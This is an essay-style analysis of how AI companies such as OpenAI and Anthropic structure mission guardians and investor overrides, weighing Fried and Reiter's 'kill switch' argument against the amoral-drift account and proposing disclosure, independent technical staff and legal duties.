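Fried and Reiter worry that guardians, who choose their own successors and can put a social mission ahead of investors' wishes, will do too much. They have found only three companies where such a mission conflicted sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies cannot use pay to steer these guardians, because nobody can measure how much they have benefited humanity. If investors cannot replace them either, they may act recklessly and harm both the investors and the mission.

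The paper calls this combination "double trouble" and finds it in two of the three companies. At Ben & Jerry's, the attempt to end sales in Israeli settlements cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value, and the ice cream stayed on sale there indefinitely. At OpenAI, the attempt to remove Altman endangered the whole company and failed. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom the paper counts among the more safety-minded researchers, later founded competitors, and Gioino adds that neither set up guardians of this kind at their new company.

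A supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can override the company's trustees. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and argue that it works mainly through deterrence, because trustees who know investors can remove them will avoid unreasonable decisions. Investors would be unlikely to use it if humanity were truly in danger, and fear of public criticism or government action might restrain them even if they wanted to.

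The paper acknowledges that this threat may lead guardians to do too little, and that guardians without an override might work well for decades, as they did at Ben & Jerry's. Fried discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of these conflicts, but readers can judge the argument without relying on that experience.

The two failures are weaker evidence than they appear. In both, the mission suffered because someone more powerful overruled the directors guarding it. Unilever sold the rights that Ben & Jerry's directors were trying to control, and OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced its board to retreat. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, faults structures like Ben & Jerry's for exposing a company's mission to an unchecked parent with different motives. If that is right, Ben & Jerry's directors needed more protection, and an investor override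 would only have helped Unilever win sooner.

Fried and Reiter's best reply is that directors who could have lost their seats would never have started the fight. That is probably true of Ben & Jerry's. It is less clear that OpenAI would have been better off with removable directors, because directors who expected investors to remove them might also have kept quiet about a chief executive they did not trust.

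The deterrent also depends on investors recognising a real danger and caring enough about it. Suppose that releasing a model would earn investors G, but has a probability p of causing harm H, of which the investors would bear a share s. They gain from the release if G is greater than psH. Society as a whole loses if G is less than pH. Investors therefore have a reason to override a justified delay whenever

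psH < G < pH.

For example, suppose a release would earn investors $10 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, 2% of which would fall on them. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the investors' part is only $1 billion, so they would gain $9 billion on average from a release that costs everyone else $49 billion. If the danger were human extinction, H would be so large that even the investors' tiny share could outweigh the profit and give them a strong reason of their own to stop. Fried and Reiter's reassurance works for that case, but it works less well for a serious cyberattack or a local epidemic, or when investors think the guardians have overestimated p.

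An override is valuable when stubborn trustees are blocking a release that would do more good than harm (G > pH). The same rule also lets investors force through a release that the trustees are right to block.

Anthropic's listing changed who could use the override. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter expected new share sales to shrink the founders' stake and weaken their ability to block other investors. Instead, the founders received the 50.1% vote that KSL describes, so investors now appear to need the founders' consent to use the override. The founders could use that position to protect the trust from investors or to resist the trust themselves.

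### Staff and suppliers with shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the danger lies elsewhere, in what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called "amoral drift", the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and run it more profitably but less ethically. Each small shareholder knows that their own decision will barely affect the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Boards that want to avoid a takeover therefore run the company less ethically themselves before a bidder can.

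OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders of this kind, but then gave shares to employees and to suppliers of computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit, as investors do, and can also cripple the company by leaving. In early 2024 a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. Staff therefore had a lot of money at risk when the board dismissed Altman.

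This account and Fried and Reiter's draw nearly opposite conclusions from the same events. In one, OpenAI's directors had too much freedom to endanger the company. In the other, they had that freedom only on paper, because people without a vote could destroy the company if the directors used it. The five days in 2023 fit the second account better, because a board strong enough to do lasting harm to investors would not have had to give way so quickly.

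If staff and suppliers already have an informal veto, giving investors a formal one adds pressure in the same direction. The chapter therefore considers ways to change what shareholders want. A company could give employees more shares after three years if it met safety goals and fewer if it did not. But someone has to judge whether it met them, and a board drifting from its mission could set easy targets. The chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. Three years may also be too short, because some dangers could take much longer to appear.

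The company could also raise money through debt whose terms get worse if it abandons its mission. One kind of bond requires no repayment if the company meets its social goals. Another charges low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes everyone else's stake. The company could use the money to pay staff and suppliers in cash rather than shares, so that fewer of them would profit from a risky release. It would be hard to find enough lenders willing to accept these terms, because the company needs many billions of dollars.

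Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, doubts that private arrangements are enough. In 2023 he argued that good corporate governance could help for a while, but that catastrophic risks called for extraordinary legal controls like those used for nuclear proliferation. After Anthropic filed to go public, Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discussed with Tallarita what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Fried and Reiter partly agree with Tallarita about the limits of private arrangements. If only one or two companies have guardians, competitors can rush to take whatever profitable opportunities the guardians turn down.

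### What would settle the dispute

Share prices cannot show which side is right about investor overrides, even with an event study like the one on Hershey. If Anthropic published strong override terms and its shares rose, Fried and Reiter could say that investors expected better discipline, while their critics could say that investors expected less interference with profit.

It would help to know which safety demands guardians drop when others can override them. If the threat of an override only disciplines guardians, they would drop poorly supported demands and keep well-supported ones. If it returns control to the people they are meant to restrain, they would also drop well-supported demands that are expensive for the company. Outside experts could test this by judging how well supported past proposals were, without knowing what each would have cost the company or what the guardians decided.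 The experts would also need records of proposals that never reached a vote, because the threat of an override can deter guardians from putting them forward.

Researchers could also compare how often Anthropic and OpenAI delay models of similar risk, and for how long. This would be weak evidence, because there are only two companies and they differ in much more than their override rules. Researchers might learn more from a single attempt to use an override, especially if the trustees had published their reasons beforehand and later events showed whether the danger was real.

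### Information, staff and duties that outlast a board

None of this evidence is public yet. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to make so little public. Anthropic could publish the documents it has kept private, and both companies could disclose who first proposed each new member, how often members attend, and when managers refuse a request for information. Details of a dangerous model may need to stay secret for a time, but a board can publish the date and length of a delay without explaining how to misuse the model.

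Overseers also need information that managers have not selected for them. Anthropic's trustees can request anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but Morley and colleagues note that the company may refuse in order to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic gives the trust a modest amount to cover its costs. A modest budget would not pay for a team able to test frontier models. At OpenAI, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and then Altman or someone acting in his place decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release, but without its own staff it will often have to rely on the work of people who report to the chief executive.

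A board could employ a small technical team with a budget fixed several years ahead, so that managers could not cut it after an unwelcome report. The team's pay should not include company shares, for the reasons *Amoral Drift* gives. Its members might still hope to work for the company later, so a waiting period before they could do so would help.

Legal duties can survive a change of board members better than good intentions can. OpenAI's charter requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, and protects them from liability to investors when they do. Fried and Reiter contrast this with Anthropic, whose directors can weigh profit against safety as they see fit. An OpenAI director who wants to delay a model can therefore tell angry investors that the charter leaves no choice. But the duty is hard to enforce against directors who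 don't want a delay, because they can usually say that the model is safe enough, and few people have standing to challenge them in court.

Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. The requirement would cover even companies that would never restrain themselves voluntarily, and so reduce the advantage of having no guardians. A captured board could still fill the committee with its friends. The law would do more if it also placed duties on the company itself, such as reporting serious incidents to a regulator, because those duties would apply whoever sat on the board.

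*Social Mission Impossible* also argues for duties on the people above the board. Under its proposal, a parent company would have to respect the mission of a benefit corporation it owns, much as directors must respect the interests of their company. Legislators could extend the idea to founders or investors who use an override, and make them show that the trustees had acted unreasonably. Anthropic's stockholders could still remove reckless trustees, but they would have to defend the decision to a judge, in a case brought by someone who did not stand to profit.
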